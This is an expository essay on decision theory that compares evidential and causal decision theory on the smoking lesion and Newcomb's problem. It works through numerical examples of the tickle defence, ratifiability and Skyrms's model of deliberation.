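# Treating one's own decision as independent of a hidden common cause

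## Choosing when a hidden factor may lie behind the choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Philosophers have long disagreed about choices that are correlated with something the agent cares about but cannot affect. Suppose that a certain gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers will then get cancer more often than other people, and a woman's decision to smoke seems to be evidence that she has the gene. Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence should count against smoking, and about whether her decision is evidence at all once her situation is described carefully.

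The gene in this story is a common cause, meaning an event or condition that causes two others and so makes them correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the simpler example of someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads but does not cause it to, since the coin's bias affects both tosses. The smoker's case is harder because one of the two correlated events is her own choice, and she cannot inspect the gene before choosing. In what follows, a hidden factor is an earlier condition that the agent cannot observe and that may have influenced both the choice and the outcome.

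### The smoking lesion

The case began as a hypothesis about real smokers. By the 1950s researchers had found much higher rates of lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and many concluded that smoking caused the cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that the correlation could have other explanations. Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*, suggested that an early, undetected cancer might incline people to smoke, or that smoking and cancer might both be "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype".

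A year later, Fisher (1958) reported some evidence from twins in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*. Identical twins share their genes and fraternal twins share only some of them, so a closer resemblance between identical twins points to a genetic influence. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 per cent of the identical pairs and 51 per cent of the fraternal pairs, which supports a link from genes to smoking. The hypothesis also requires a link from the same genes to lung cancer, but Fisher only expected that groups which differ genetically would differ in their cancers too.

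Fisher was wrong about the main question, since smoking does cause lung cancer. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a blog post on the episode, reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive, whereas the cigarette executives had plenty of evidence against their own product. The companies also promoted the genetic story. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they did so because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. But one of the two main theories of rational choice seems to imply that people who believe it should stop.

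In a 1972 letter, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks two explanations of the statistics equally likely (*Letter to David Lewis*, 1980). One is that smoking causes cancer. The other is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a genetic tendency to the sort of nerves that often incline people to smoke. The man has no independent way to find out whether he has such nerves. Later versions usually drop the first explanation and stipulate that smoking is harmless. This version is called the smoking lesion, where the "lesion" is whatever inborn condition causes both the smoking and the cancer (here, a gene). *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a doctoral dissertation, already listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to the orthodox theory of the day.

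### Newcomb's problem

The other standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

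Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains, so two-boxing is said to dominate one-boxing. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Nozick's point was that two principles of choice conflict here, though each seems indisputable.

The story as told does not mention a common cause, but it is natural to add one. In the textbook's version, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before, and the state of that brain leads to both the forecast and the next day's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as an uncontentious way to fill in the story. On that reading, the two cases have the same causal structure, with the brain state in place of the gene and the contents of the box in place of the cancer. Much of the later argument is about whether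 the two cases should be treated the same way.

### Two ways to score an act

Suppose that 30 per cent of people have the gene, and that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers smoke. Whether or not they smoke, 50 per cent of carriers and 5 per cent of non-carriers get cancer. The agent assigns a value of 10 to smoking and −100 to cancer. She knows these figures but not whether she has the gene.

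In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 carry the gene, and 240 of them smoke. Of the 700 who do not carry it, 140 smoke. Carriers therefore make up 240 of the 380 smokers, or 63 per cent, but only 60 of the 620 abstainers, or about 10 per cent. If the agent applies these statistics to herself, they become her credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Before she chooses, her credence that she has the gene is 30 per cent. It is 63 per cent on the supposition that she smokes and about 10 per cent on the supposition that she abstains.

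The figures give the value of each act in each state. For instance, a carrier who smokes gains 10 and has an even chance of losing 100, for an expected value of −40.

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −40 | 5 |
| Abstain | −50 | −5 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both columns, so it dominates, just as two-boxing does. The two main theories disagree about how much weight each column should get.

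Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should choose the act that, taken as news, indicates the best expected outcome. Its classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's, from the 1960s. It weights each state by the agent's credence in that state given the act:

EDT score of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(A & K)

Here A is an act, K runs over the possible states of the world, U(A & K) is the value of doing A in state K, and P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she does A. The sign Σ means adding up the products for all the states.

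Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act she expects to bring about the best outcome, with everything she cannot affect held fixed. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis the formula differs in one place:

CDT score of A = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

The states K must now describe matters beyond the agent's control, and each gets its unconditional credence, which is the same for every act. Stalnaker reached the same result differently in his letter, by replacing the credence in a state given the act with the credence in a conditional, "if I were to do A, K would obtain". Since smoking doesn't affect anyone's genes, the agent's credence that she would have the gene if she were to smoke equals her credence that she has it.

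For the smoker the sums run as follows, with the gene's probability rounded in the EDT rows.

| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, smoke | 0.632 × (−40) + 0.368 × 5 | −23.4 |
| EDT, abstain | 0.097 × (−50) + 0.903 × (−5) | −9.4 |
| CDT, smoke | 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 5 | −8.5 |
| CDT, abstain | 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × (−5) | −18.5 |

EDT favours abstaining by 14 points and CDT favours smoking by 10. The CDT margin equals the value of smoking, since smoking makes no other difference. The EDT margin comes from the risk of cancer, which is 33.4 per cent given smoking and 9.4 per cent given abstaining. If there were no gene and smoking itself raised the risk from 9.4 to 33.4 per cent, EDT's scores would be the same, but CDT would also favour abstaining. The textbook says of its own, simpler smoking example that it should make no difference to a follower of EDT whether smoking causes cancer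 or merely indicates a predisposition to it.

The same split appears in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is 95 per cent confident in the predictor and values only money, the textbook's EDT scores are 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. Under CDT, two-boxing scores 1,000 higher than one-boxing, however confident the agent is that the million is there.

Defenders of CDT find EDT's advice to the smoker perverse. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat such a correlation as a reason to act, since the agent would change the evidence while knowing that she was not changing the facts. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), called it "an irrational policy of managing the news". Both criticisms presuppose that the act carries news. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) explains that, on orthodox CDT, an act can inform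 the agent about factors outside her control, but she should ignore that information when she decides. So CDT leaves open whether the smoker's choice is informative, and the answer makes no difference to what she should choose.

A follower of EDT cannot be so relaxed, and for her the notion of screening off matters a great deal. One thing screens off a second from a third when, once the first is known, the second gives no further information about the third. In the example the gene screens off smoking from cancer:

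P(cancer | gene & smoking) = P(cancer | gene) = 0.5

The same holds among people without the gene, at 5 per cent. Smoking is evidence about cancer only because it is evidence about the gene. If the agent already knew whether she had the gene, lighting a cigarette would give her no further evidence about cancer, and the two theories would agree. Since she doesn't know, EDT can permit smoking only if something she does know screens off her act from the gene. The usual candidate is the craving itself, known in the literature as a tickle.

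### Three senses of independence

The claim that the smoker's choice is independent of her genes is ambiguous, because "independent" can mean several things.

The textbook illustrates this with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. This is a dominance argument, and it is plainly bad, because studying improves her chance of passing. If she is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not, she cannot assign passing and failing the same probabilities under both options. Dominance reasoning requires states that are independent of the acts. The smoker who says "whatever genes I have, I am better off by 10" reasons the same way, and whether she makes the student's mistake depends on which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires.

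There are at least three candidates.

- *Causal independence*: the choice does not cause the factor or alter it.
- *Chance independence*: the objective chance of the choice, meaning its probability as a matter of fact and whatever anyone believes, is the same with the factor as without it.
- *Evidential independence*: the choice gives the agent no news of the factor, so that her credence in the factor is the same on the supposition of either act.

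According to the textbook, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ in the kind of independence they require between states and acts, which is causal for CDT and evidential for EDT.

In the running example, causal independence holds because smoking does not give anyone the gene. Evidential independence fails because the agent's credence in having the gene is 63 per cent given smoking and 10 per cent given not smoking. So a choice can be strong evidence about a factor it does not affect. If the population figures are also the chances for each individual, chance independence fails as well, because a carrier has an 80 per cent chance of smoking and a non-carrier has a 20 per cent chance.

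Chance independence and evidential independence can also each hold without the other. Suppose the gene happens to have no effect on whether a particular woman smokes, so her chance of smoking is 50 per cent with or without it. She does not know this, so she relies on the population figures. Her choice has chance independence from the gene, but her credences still move to 63 or 10 per cent depending on what she chooses, and by the EDT formula she should abstain. The figures are wrong for her case, though she may be reasonable to use them given what she knows.

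Suppose instead that an ordinary carrier takes a blood test before deciding and learns that she has the gene. The test changes only what she knows. The gene still influences her as strongly as before, and her chance of smoking is still 80 per cent. But her credence in the gene is now 100 per cent whichever act she supposes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. EDT therefore assigns −40 to smoking and −50 to abstaining, as CDT does, and both theories allow her to smoke.

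The smoking lesion proper has no blood test, so the agent could escape the gene's influence only if some other step open to her made her act uninformative about the gene. Accounts differ on when an agent may choose as though her decision gave no evidence about a factor she can neither observe nor affect. The main ones appeal to her knowledge of her own desires, to the effect of deliberation on her credences, to the idea that a choice is an intervention from outside the causal system, or to the claim that a deliberating agent has no credences about her own acts. CDT treats the evidence as irrelevant to the choice, while EDT gives it weight wherever it remains. Functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it, treats a predictor differently from a gene.

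## The tickle defence: knowing one's own desires

A blood test would let the smoker treat her choice as independent of the gene, because she would already know whether she had it. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in a 1981 paper, and at greater length in his book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), that a rational agent does not need the test. If the gene makes people smoke by making them want to smoke, then a woman who knows her own desires already has all the evidence about the gene that her choice could give her. Her desires may suggest that she has the gene, but that evidence is the same whether or not she smokes. Eells concluded that EDT recommends the same act as CDT to anyone who knows her own desires.

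### Eells's argument

Eells needed to explain how a gene could cause a rational person to smoke. He assumed that it does so by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option by her own lights, and that she believes this about herself. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that, on this assumption, the gene can influence a rational agent's choice in any number of ways, but only through her probabilities and the values she puts on outcomes. Decision theory gives the assumption some support, since EDT and CDT both calculate the rational choice from those two inputs.

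A choice depends on how an agent reasons as well as on what she believes and wants. A gene might leave a woman's desires alone but make her reason badly, or make her follow CDT where she would otherwise have followed EDT. Two women with identical beliefs and desires would then differ in how likely they were to smoke, and knowing her own desires would not tell either of them everything relevant. Eells excluded this with the further assumption that the agent believes the common cause has too little influence on her reasoning to change which act comes out as correct. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) quotes his reason, which is that the influence of whatever made her rational (her training, her genetic make-up and so on) "will be overwhelming". The assumption is only about what she believes, so the argument applies to her even if the belief is false. It does not apply to someone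 who has reason to suspect that the gene has affected her judgement.

The agent must also know what her beliefs and desires are. Huttegger distinguishes a tickle from a metatickle. A tickle, in the narrow sense, is any reliable signal of the hidden state, such as a twitch in her little finger that she feels exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. No agent can count on having one. A metatickle is a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires, and Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has one available.

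Call that proposition T. Khan sets out the rest of the argument in symbols. If the gene affects the act only through T, then people with the same T are equally likely to smoke whether or not they carry the gene:

P(smoke | T & gene) = P(smoke | T & no gene)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so smoking is no sign of the gene among people with the same T:

P(gene | T & smoke) = P(gene | T & abstain)

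An agent who knows her beliefs and desires is certain of T, which means that these are simply her credences about herself.

There remains a step from the gene to the cancer. Her credence in cancer, given either act, is an average of the risk with the gene and the risk without it, weighted by her credence in the gene. The weights are now the same for both acts. The risks are the same too, provided that the gene screens off smoking from cancer, as it does in the running example. It follows that

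P(cancer | T & smoke) = P(cancer | T & abstain)

and the EDT formula gives the same result as the CDT formula.

Eells meant the argument to cover Newcomb's problem as well. In that problem, the brain state takes the place of the gene, and an agent who knows T should regard her choice as irrelevant to what is in the opaque box and take both boxes. Some defenders of EDT don't want this result because they think one-boxing is correct.

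The difference between tickles and metatickles mattered in the early exchanges. *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (Jackson and Pargetter 1983) was one of the first attacks on the defence. A 1985 anthology reprinted it with a postscript by Jackson on the metatickle version, and Eells replied to Jackson and Pargetter in the same volume.

### The smoker who notices a craving

Suppose that the gene in the running example works through a craving, which 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers feel. Of those who feel it, 87.5 per cent go on to smoke, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who do not, whether or not they carry the gene. As before, 80 per cent of carriers smoke (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125), and 20 per cent of non-carriers do.

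In the group of 1,000 people, 270 carriers and 70 non-carriers have the craving. A woman who notices it in herself should therefore put her probability of having the gene at 270 in 340, or 79 per cent. She can do this before she chooses whether to smoke, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Among people with the craving, seven in eight carriers and seven in eight non-carriers smoke, so carriers make up 79 per cent of both the smokers and the abstainers.

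EDT now scores smoking at −30.7 and abstaining at −40.7. Both scores are lower than they were when she knew nothing about her craving (−23.4 and −9.4), because she has learned that she probably has the gene. The gap between them is 10, the value of smoking, just as it is under CDT. A woman who is sure that she has no craving puts the gene at 5 per cent either way and should also smoke, by 3.0 to −7.0. (The example keeps the value of smoking at 10 for everyone, so the craving is an urge over and above that ordinary liking.)

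As with the blood test, the gene influences her as strongly as before, but that influence is now escapable because she can no longer learn anything about the gene from whether she gives in to the craving.

### Dropping the conjunctive fork

Eells's original argument relied on the gene to screen off smoking from cancer. In this arrangement, called a conjunctive fork, the two effects are independent of each other given the common cause, and also given its absence. But a common cause need not screen off its effects from each other. Suppose that the gene has a mild form and a severe form, and that the severe form brings both a stronger craving and a higher risk of cancer. Among all carriers, smokers would then get cancer more often than abstainers, even though smoking harmed nobody. A woman who knew only that she was a carrier could still learn about her cancer risk from the fact that she smoked.

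Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT without assuming a conjunctive fork. They wrote that, on this approach, the theory's assumptions concern the nature of rational deliberation and not the nature of causality. Suppose an agent knows which option her beliefs and desires favour. If she is rational, she will normally take that option. If she does something else, it will be because she slipped between deliberating and acting. So she can learn from her act only whether she slipped, and if she thinks slips are unrelated to whether she will get cancer, the act gives her no evidence about cancer. The argument does not depend on the details of how the gene is linked to the disease.

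The defence then depends on the assumption about slips. Eells and Sober required only that the agent believe the direction of a slip to be "random with respect to the outcome". Armendt (1988) quotes and disputes this passage in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*.

### Factors that bypass desire

Armendt's objection uses a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but believes that the other's choice is highly correlated with his own. Eells can answer this version of the case, because a prisoner who knows his own beliefs, desires and deliberation can screen off the other's choice from his own. Van Fraassen added that either prisoner may fail to carry out his choice, for example by deciding to inform but then keeping quiet, and that the two prisoners' tendencies to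 slip are correlated. These slips don't come from beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing about those won't screen off one prisoner's slip from the other's. EDT then recommends silence again, which Armendt considers the wrong decision.

To block this, the defender of EDT needs what Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. In the smoker's case, this would require that among carriers who share her beliefs and desires, as many people decide to abstain but smoke as decide to smoke but abstain, and that the same holds among non-carriers. The proportion who smoke in each group would then equal the proportion who decide to smoke, so if the decision is not evidence of the gene, the act is not either.

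Eells and Sober expected an agent to believe something of this kind because she is supposed to be facing a problem to which standards of rational decision apply. She could hardly think they applied if she believed that her act would fit the correlation whatever conclusion she reached. They allowed that CDT may do better when a hidden factor sometimes causes the irrational act, but only to the extent that she should not be applying those standards in that situation. Armendt accepted that rational choice has little point when a person will do the same thing whatever she decides, but he denied that lopsided slips have to be anywhere near that bad before EDT goes wrong.

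The running example supports his claim. Suppose the smoker knows she has the craving but believes the gene also weakens self-control: two-thirds of carriers who decide to abstain smoke anyway, while non-carriers always do what they decide. As before, one in eight people with the craving decides to abstain, whether or not they have the gene. Successfully abstaining is now a sign of not having the gene. Her credence that she has it is 81 per cent given that she smokes and 56 per cent given that she abstains. EDT narrowly favours abstaining, which has an expected utility of −30.3, against −31.4 for smoking. Deliberating still has a point for her, because a third of carriers who decide to abstain succeed.

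I think the philosopher Arif Ahmed has a better reply on EDT's behalf than the one about when rational standards apply.

According to Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's work, Ahmed holds that smoking and not smoking are not really options for a person in this position. She can choose something more like trying to smoke, which is not evidence of the gene, though smoking may be. Described this way, the example gives the same answer as CDT. Her credence in the gene is 79 per cent whichever way she decides. Deciding to smoke scores −30.7 and deciding to abstain scores −35.4. The score for abstaining is less bad than before because many who decide to abstain end up enjoying a cigarette. The same move works for the prisoners, since one man's decision to inform is not evidence of which way the other will slip.

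Redescribing the options does not help if the gene affects how the agent decides. If carriers tended to become followers of CDT, for example, a decision to smoke would be a sign of the gene even among people with the same cravings. The agent would have to know which rule she follows as well as what she wants. Eells could omit this requirement only because he assumed that the common cause does not affect which rule she follows.

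### How well the agent must know herself

The calculation with the craving also assumed that the agent cannot be mistaken about whether she has it. Suppose instead that she has a 90 per cent chance of being right, whether or not she has the craving. Suppose too that her chance of smoking depends on the craving itself, not on whether she thinks she has it.

A woman who thinks she has the craving then puts her probability of having the gene at 77 per cent if she smokes and 34 per cent if she abstains. Her choice is again evidence about the gene because it helps show whether she is right about the craving. The table compares her with the agents described so far.

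| What she knows of her craving | Gene, if she smokes | Gene, if she abstains | EDT, smoke | EDT, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 10% | −23.4 | −9.4 |
| Sure that she has it | 79% | 79% | −30.7 | −40.7 |
| Thinks she has it, 90% reliable | 77% | 34% | −29.7 | −20.5 |
| Thinks she lacks it, 90% reliable | 26% | 5% | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Abstaining scores about 9 points higher than smoking for the woman who thinks she has the craving, while the woman who thinks she lacks it should smoke, though only by a small margin. In this example EDT favours abstaining whenever the choice would shift the agent's credence in the gene by more than about 22 percentage points, because a shift of that size offsets the value of smoking. For someone who thinks she has the craving, EDT favours smoking only if her introspection is more than about 97 per cent reliable. The exact threshold depends on the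 stakes, but merely good introspection may fall short of it.

Lewis, who thought the non-causal theory sometimes gives wrong answers, made this kind of objection in 1981. He allowed that the tickle defence might succeed for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he saw no reason to restrict decision theory to such agents. People with imperfect self-knowledge also have to choose, and we can ask whether a theory would guide them well.

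Eells could reply that he never claimed more. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as claiming that EDT will give correct prescriptions if the decision maker appropriately monitors his deliberation, for example by knowing his own beliefs and desires. That reply is consistent, but EDT would still give bad advice to the people Lewis had in mind, unless there is some reason why they fall outside the theory's scope.

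Ahmed, citing the philosopher Paul Horwich, suggested that someone without full information about her credences and values could not apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz rejects this because, under decision theory, an agent should choose whatever is best relative to her actual beliefs and desires. She can do that reliably without being able to report them, or even while completely ignorant of them. Schwarz also doesn't find it far-fetched that desires unknown to the agent drive some of her acts, since they do according to many popular psychological theories.

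This disagreement matters for the 90 per cent calculation, which assumed that the craving influenced the woman's choice directly. If she acted only on what she believed her desires to be, everyone with the same opinion of their craving would be equally likely to smoke, whether or not that opinion was correct. The opinion would then screen off her choice from the gene even if it was often wrong, and smoking would be the better choice. So the tickle defence can work for an agent with poor introspection, but only if her unnoticed desires don't influence what she does. Schwarz seems right that rationality alone does not guarantee this.

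Ahmed also suggested that an agent who starts out ignorant of her desire would discover it by deliberating. As she settles on smoking, she becomes confident that she will smoke, and from this she can infer the desire. Schwarz answers that the information comes too late. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind, and EDT can no longer assign any value to abstaining, because she gives it a probability of zero. While she is only fairly confident, supposing that she smokes is still bad news. Huttegger makes a related complaint that Eells's basic argument leaves it unclear whether the beliefs and desires in T are those the agent begins with or those she arrives at. Later work on the dynamics of deliberation tries to fill this gap.

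Even perfect self-knowledge may not make EDT and CDT agree completely. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) found it plausible that ideal agents attentive to their metatickles would never face some of the usual conflicts. But he argued that ideal followers of the two theories would still act differently in certain Newcomb problems where neither option is better in every state. They would also hope for different things when somebody else was choosing. Suppose a smoker's sister knows the population figures but not whether the smoker has a craving. If she judges the choice as news, she should hope the smoker abstains, even though the smoker, who knows her own craving, has every reason to smoke. Sobel thought this difference in hopes was relevant if a theory of rational choice ought to fit smoothly with a theory of what it is rational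 to want to be true.

### Whether a felt tickle changes the case

One objection to the tickle defence is that it avoids the smoking lesion problem instead of solving it, because a woman who can feel the tickle is no longer in the case as described. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum post on "Solomon's problem" (a name for cases built like the smoking lesion), concludes that the defence does not apply to the standard medical version and is trivial where it does apply.

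In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defines Newcomb's problem so that nothing the participant knows while deliberating should alter her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, given either choice. This includes what she notices about herself, such as an initial inclination to take one box. Suppose that the predictor's accuracy is 95 per cent, and that the participant has a tickle that screens off her choice from the prediction. Her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing is then some number p, whatever she does. For her, the predictor is right with probability p if she takes one box and 1 − p if she takes both. Those two numbers add up to 1, so they cannot both be 95 per cent. A participant with such a tickle is therefore not facing Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

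A proponent of the tickle defence can accept all of this. If an agent who knows her own mind could never have the credences described in the story, the story is not a counterexample to EDT for agents like her, and stipulating the credences does not make them reasonable. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, asked in 2018 for a fully described case and a convincing explanation of how a rational person could come to have the required conditional probabilities. Definitions alone will not meet that challenge, and Neal tries to meet it with detailed scenarios in which a predictor exploits ordinary statistical patterns.

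Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, describes a predictor that poses a more direct problem for the defence. A simple predictor might base the forecast on the participant's inclination to take one box or two. A participant who knows her own inclination can then regard her choice as irrelevant to the forecast. But suppose she learns that the predictor also tracks whether people follow through on their inclinations. Among people inclined to take one box, the forecast is 95 per cent accurate both for those who do so and for those who change their minds and take two. Knowing her inclination then makes no difference to EDT's valuations, which remain 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both. Stern reports that philosophers now widely acknowledge cases like this, in which the evidence available to the agent does not screen off her act.

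A defender of Eells could reply that whatever leads her to change her mind must also lie in her beliefs and desires, so a fuller description of them would screen off her act from the common cause. That may be true by the time she acts, but she needs the fuller description while she is still choosing, when she may not yet know whether she will follow through. The gene in the smoking lesion case doesn't raise this problem as long as it works only through a craving that she can notice before she chooses.

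### Ahmed's narrower defence

Ahmed defended EDT on medical cases in 2005 and returned to them in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), where the argument has two premises. The first is that the undesirable condition causes the tempting act only through the desires and beliefs the agent has before she decides. The second is that she knows enough about those desires and beliefs that she learns nothing more about them from her act. It follows that she should not regard either option as evidence of the condition. She does not need complete self-knowledge, only knowledge of the part of her psychology through which the condition works.

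He supports the premise about desires by appealing to real medical conditions. Smoking seems to increase the desire to smoke by activating a reward pathway in the brain, and other addictive drugs may do something similar. A lesion that made people smoke would most plausibly work the same way. It would be stranger if it left their desires unchanged and interfered with their reasoning or the movement of their hands. The defence is therefore a claim about which cases are realistic, and a philosopher can still imagine a lesion that doesn't affect desire.

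Ahmed also tried to weaken the premise about self-knowledge. In Schwarz's reconstruction, the argument assumes that under EDT the smoker should abstain, that she knows smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that she knows this would be her reason if she abstained. If she abstains, she learns only that she did so because smoking was worse news. She may conclude that she is inclined to follow EDT, but she learns nothing about whether she has the gene. So smoking was not worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

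Schwarz, who is not sure he fully follows this reasoning, offers a case it does not cover. Imagine a gene that causes cancer and also gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent does not have the gene and would much rather be healthy than smoke, but she knows neither fact about herself. She believes that everyone with the gene smokes. If a fifth of people without the gene also smoke, and the other figures are as in the running example, her credence that she has the gene is 68 per cent given that she smokes and zero given that she abstains. Using her actual values, abstaining scores −5 and smoking about −26 under EDT, whereas smoking scores higher under CDT.

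Ahmed's argument fails here because the woman does not know whether smoking is bad news for her. If she had the gene, she would welcome it. Schwarz expects that Ahmed might call the case unrealistic, and replies that EDT is in trouble if the case even makes sense, though he is not fully convinced that it does. People do misjudge how strongly they want things, but it is harder to believe that a woman could have a craving that outweighs cancer and be unable to tell. That seems to favour Ahmed in ordinary medical cases.

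Unlike Eells, Ahmed does not use the defence to argue for two-boxing. He says that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem, and he argues separately that EDT is right to recommend taking one box in it. According to Schwarz, the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts are versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma, the kind of choice that van Fraassen's two prisoners face. Two players may resemble each other in how they reason as well as in what they want, so a player who knew her own desires perfectly could still learn from her choice what the other was likely to do.

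## Deliberation as a way to independence

Eells's agent has to know her beliefs and desires before she chooses. In 1981 Richard Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, defended the theory with a version of the idea in which this self-knowledge comes later. He thought that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has when she finishes deliberating, whatever they were when she began. Her choice may be evidence about the hidden factor at the start, but by the end she has already taken that evidence into account, so the act itself adds none. Huttegger points out that this version requires only a correlation in the agent's own credences, not a common cause. But it works only if deliberation removes that correlation, and Jeffrey did not explain how it would.

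### Ratifiability

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey turned the idea into a test. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an act, works out what her credences would then be, and uses them to score all her options. If the supposed act scores highest, it is ratifiable. Jeffrey advised choosing ratifiable acts.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made the test precise. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

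Σ P(K | A) × U(A & K) ≥ Σ P(K | A) × U(B & K)

The left side is the ordinary EDT score of A. The right side scores B with the same credences, P(K | A), whereas EDT would use P(K | B).

In Newcomb's problem with a 95 per cent reliable predictor, the test gives these scores:

| Act she supposes she has decided on | Score of one box | Score of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 950,000 | 951,000 |
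| Both boxes | 50,000 | 51,000 |

An agent who had decided to take one box would be confident that it contained the million, and would wish she were also taking the $1,000. So one-boxing is not ratifiable, but two-boxing is. The smoking case is similar. If the smoker supposes that she has decided to abstain, her credence that she has the gene is about 10 per cent, and smoking scores 0.6 while abstaining scores −9.4.

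These are CDT's answers, but Skyrms doubted that they could also count as EDT's. The states K in his formula must be outside the agent's influence, so she needs causal judgement to pick them out. Once she has done so, she could simply use the CDT formula.

Jeffrey's informal version avoids causal notions, but it fails when a person can decide on one thing and do another. In van Fraassen's example, two prisoners' slips between decision and act are correlated. A prisoner who imagines that he has decided to inform will expect the other to have decided the same. But if he then slips and keeps quiet, the other probably does too, and both get shorter sentences. Keeping quiet therefore looks better even supposing he has decided to inform, so informing is not ratifiable. Jeffrey discussed the case in his book, and in *Decision*, a later chapter, he conceded that ratifiability "proved to break down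 in certain cases". Informing remains ratifiable on Skyrms's formula, but only because the formula, like CDT, leaves out what the alternative act would indicate.

Some philosophers wanted to add the test to CDT instead. Armendt discusses one of their cases, in which the agent has three options and an accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
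|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. An agent who had decided on A would expect that the predictor had not forecast C, and would prefer B. If she had decided on C, she would prefer A. But suppose she now thinks it 60 per cent likely that the predictor forecast C. CDT then gives A 3.4, C 3.2 and B 2.4, and Armendt thinks she should choose A. He adds that she should use anything she learns while deliberating, but that CDT already allows for this. In other cases no option is ratifiable, and Schwarz complains that rules based on ratifiability often give no answer in just the cases they were meant to settle.

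### Skyrms's deliberator

Ratifiability compares the agent's present credences with those she would have after deciding, but doesn't describe how she gets from one to the other. Skyrms modelled that process in the 1980s. At each moment the agent has some probability of taking both boxes. This probability rises while two-boxing has the higher expected utility, falls while one-boxing does, and stays the same when they tie. Since her choice is correlated with the forecast, her new probability of two-boxing is evidence about what is in the opaque box. She uses that evidence to recalculate the expected utilities, then adjusts her probability again.

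For a follower of EDT, the result depends on whether two conditional probabilities change as she deliberates: that of the million being there given that she takes one box, and given that she takes both. If these stay at 90 and 10 per cent, the scores stay at 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, and she becomes ever surer that she will take one. The tickle defence implies that the probabilities should change, because she learns about her own attitudes as she deliberates. Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of either act.

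That may not be enough to get her to two-box. One-boxing is ahead by 1,000,000 times the gap, minus 1,000, so two-boxing takes the lead only if the gap falls below 0.001. But the gap now depends on her probability of two-boxing, which has been falling all this time.

In an example from Jeffrey's *Decision*, the agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. Her ticket determines how many boxes she takes, and the predictor's determines the forecast. If she starts out thinking every proportion equally likely, her probability of two-boxing is 50 per cent and the gap is one third. One-boxing then has a much higher expected payoff, so under Skyrms's rule she moves towards it by becoming more confident that most tickets are marked "1". That also makes her more confident that the million is there whatever she draws.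 When her probability of two-boxing has fallen to 1 in 999, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts have the same expected payoff.

She stays there. If her probability of two-boxing fell, the gap would drop below 0.001, two-boxing would look better, and the probability would rise again. If it rose, one-boxing would look better and the probability would fall back. Only an agent who began with a probability of two-boxing above 998 in 999 would become certain of taking both boxes. Everyone else ends up almost sure of one-boxing but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

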